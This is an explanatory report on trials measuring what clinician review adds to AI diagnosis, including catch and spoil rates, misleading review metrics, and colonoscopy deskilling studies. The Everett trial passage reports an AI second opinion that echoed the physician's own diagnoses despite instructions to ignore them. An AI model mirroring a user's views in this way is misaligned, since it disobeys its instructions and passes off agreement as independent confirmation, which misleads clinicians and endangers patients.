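To measure what clinician review adds, a trial has to score the AI on its own as well as the doctor using it. Trials commonly compare doctors with and without AI, which shows what the AI adds. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without the AI and 75% with it.

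*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US physicians on written cases at the end of 2023, with half of them allowed to use a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). Many doctors had never used such a tool, and one explanation at the time for why it helped them so little was that they did not know how to prompt it.

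Some of the same researchers then built a version meant for collaboration. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested it on 70 physicians with the same cases. The AI and the physician each analysed the case, and the software then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, but neither did better than the AI alone.

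The gain came mostly from avoiding very poor answers. But in the group that saw the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps worsened in 12 cases and improved in 52 after the physician consulted it. The physician's answers also influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the researchers had told the model to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them before making its list, and 3% of the time when it had not. A clinician who takes such agreement as confirmation may not realize that their own answers influenced it.

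*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports enough counts to calculate a catch rate and a spoil rate. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 736 questions, saw an answer from a tool called CORA and could then revise their own. CORA was wrong 92 times, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those cases, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right 644 times, and the physicians still gave a wrong final answer in 67 of those cases, a spoil rate of 10%. They finished with 608 right answers, 36 fewer than if they had accepted all of CORA's answers.

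| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (averages) | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% |
| CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

By these figures, doctors gave better answers with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI gave alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. They had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, which may have made them reluctant to change it, and the questions used to test CORA came from public tests that its underlying model may have seen in training. Everett and colleagues scored the AI on only 30 responses. Most importantly, written cases give the AI a history that a doctor has already gathered by questioning and examining a patient.

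A newer trial found the same ordering with a stronger model and more realistic questions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) gave 101 US generalists cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but worse plans than the leading models wrote alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI and left out many of its sound suggestions. Adding all of its recommendations to their own would have produced plans that beat both the physicians and GPT-5.4, so the doctors did know things that the AI had missed.

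The scoring may exaggerate the gap because it penalised plans for omitting any appropriate step, and a busy physician may not write down routine advice that a language model includes. But omissions also made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors, so a reviewer who looks for missing steps could add a lot.

Clinicians sometimes outperform the software. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts did better than a specially trained model on all four tasks across 200 cases, and the model's help barely changed their diagnostic accuracy. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, many outside medicine. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

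*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose a doctor and a program read the same blood result and both suspect an infection. The doctor may treat the program's opinion as fresh evidence and become too confident, although it adds nothing to what the doctor already knew. When each has different information, combining their opinions helps even if the doctor does it imperfectly. But as the program improves, the doctor's mistakes in weighing the two opinions eventually outweigh the benefit of the doctor's extra information. On this account, review is most valuable when the clinician knows something the program doesn't, such as how the patient looks or what the family said.

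### Why edits, overrides and satisfaction mislead

An override rate that matches the software's error rate doesn't show that the clinician is catching errors. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and a clinician overrides 50. If the clinician picks them at random, only two or three of the overrides will be correct, and the other 47 or so will replace good advice. The check in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would detect a reviewer who never overrides anything, but not one who overrides at random at the error rate.

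Edit counts also don't show whether clinician review made a note more accurate. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* reports that when clinicians reworded an AI scribe's draft, they more often added expressions of uncertainty than removed them. Those edits may have corrected overstatements or reflected a cautious style.

Some edits add errors. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes editing AI drafts directly and sometimes telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. A hospital that counted those changes as evidence of careful review would be counting some errors as benefits of review.

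Satisfaction is an even weaker guide to accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 95% of the physicians enjoyed working with the tool and nearly all said its recommendations made them more confident, including physicians whose answers it had made worse. Volunteers for a study of AI are also likely to be keen on it.

Doctors' impressions of time saved can also mislead. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts about as good as their own reports but did not feel they had saved time, because they still had to verify everything. Researchers timed the Seoul physicians, who took a median of 32 seconds with a draft and 69.5 without one. The tasks differed, and the Seoul physicians had seen each case an hour earlier, which would have made checking faster. Doctors in both studies had time to check, so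 neither study shows how much checking they would do on a busy shift.

### Does relying on AI erode the skill to check it?

If doctors lose the ability to do a task unaided, their catch rate may fall over the years, and a measurement taken when the software was new will overstate the value of their review. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI to help find polyps during some colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

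Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that it is unclear how all of the later patients came to have a colonoscopy without AI. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which matters because doctors who look for less time find fewer growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

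That last objection is a strong argument against lost skill, but doctors who use AI on some days may still pay less attention on the days without it. Patients would be no better off than if the doctors had lost skill, but the remedy would be different, since an inattentive doctor doesn't need retraining.

A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

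| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. That range includes a modest loss but not the 31% drop in odds in Poland. The two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI completely instead of alternating between working with and without it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial is weaker evidence about the inexperienced group.

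*Augmentation or erosion?* identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. Together, the Polish and Norwegian results justify monitoring but don't establish that using AI for a few months makes doctors worse. Finding a polyp is also a different task from spotting a false sentence in a note. As a rough illustration, if the 21% relative fall in Poland applied to the weaker reviewer in the worked example, that doctor would catch 13 of the 50 errors instead of 17. A hospital could test for skill loss by regularly having doctors look for planted errors without the software's help.

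Trainees may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors. A small study in medicine had the opposite result. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. Software that points to a polyp shows a trainee what to look for, but a finished note or diagnosis may teach less because the trainee can sign it without working out how to reach it.
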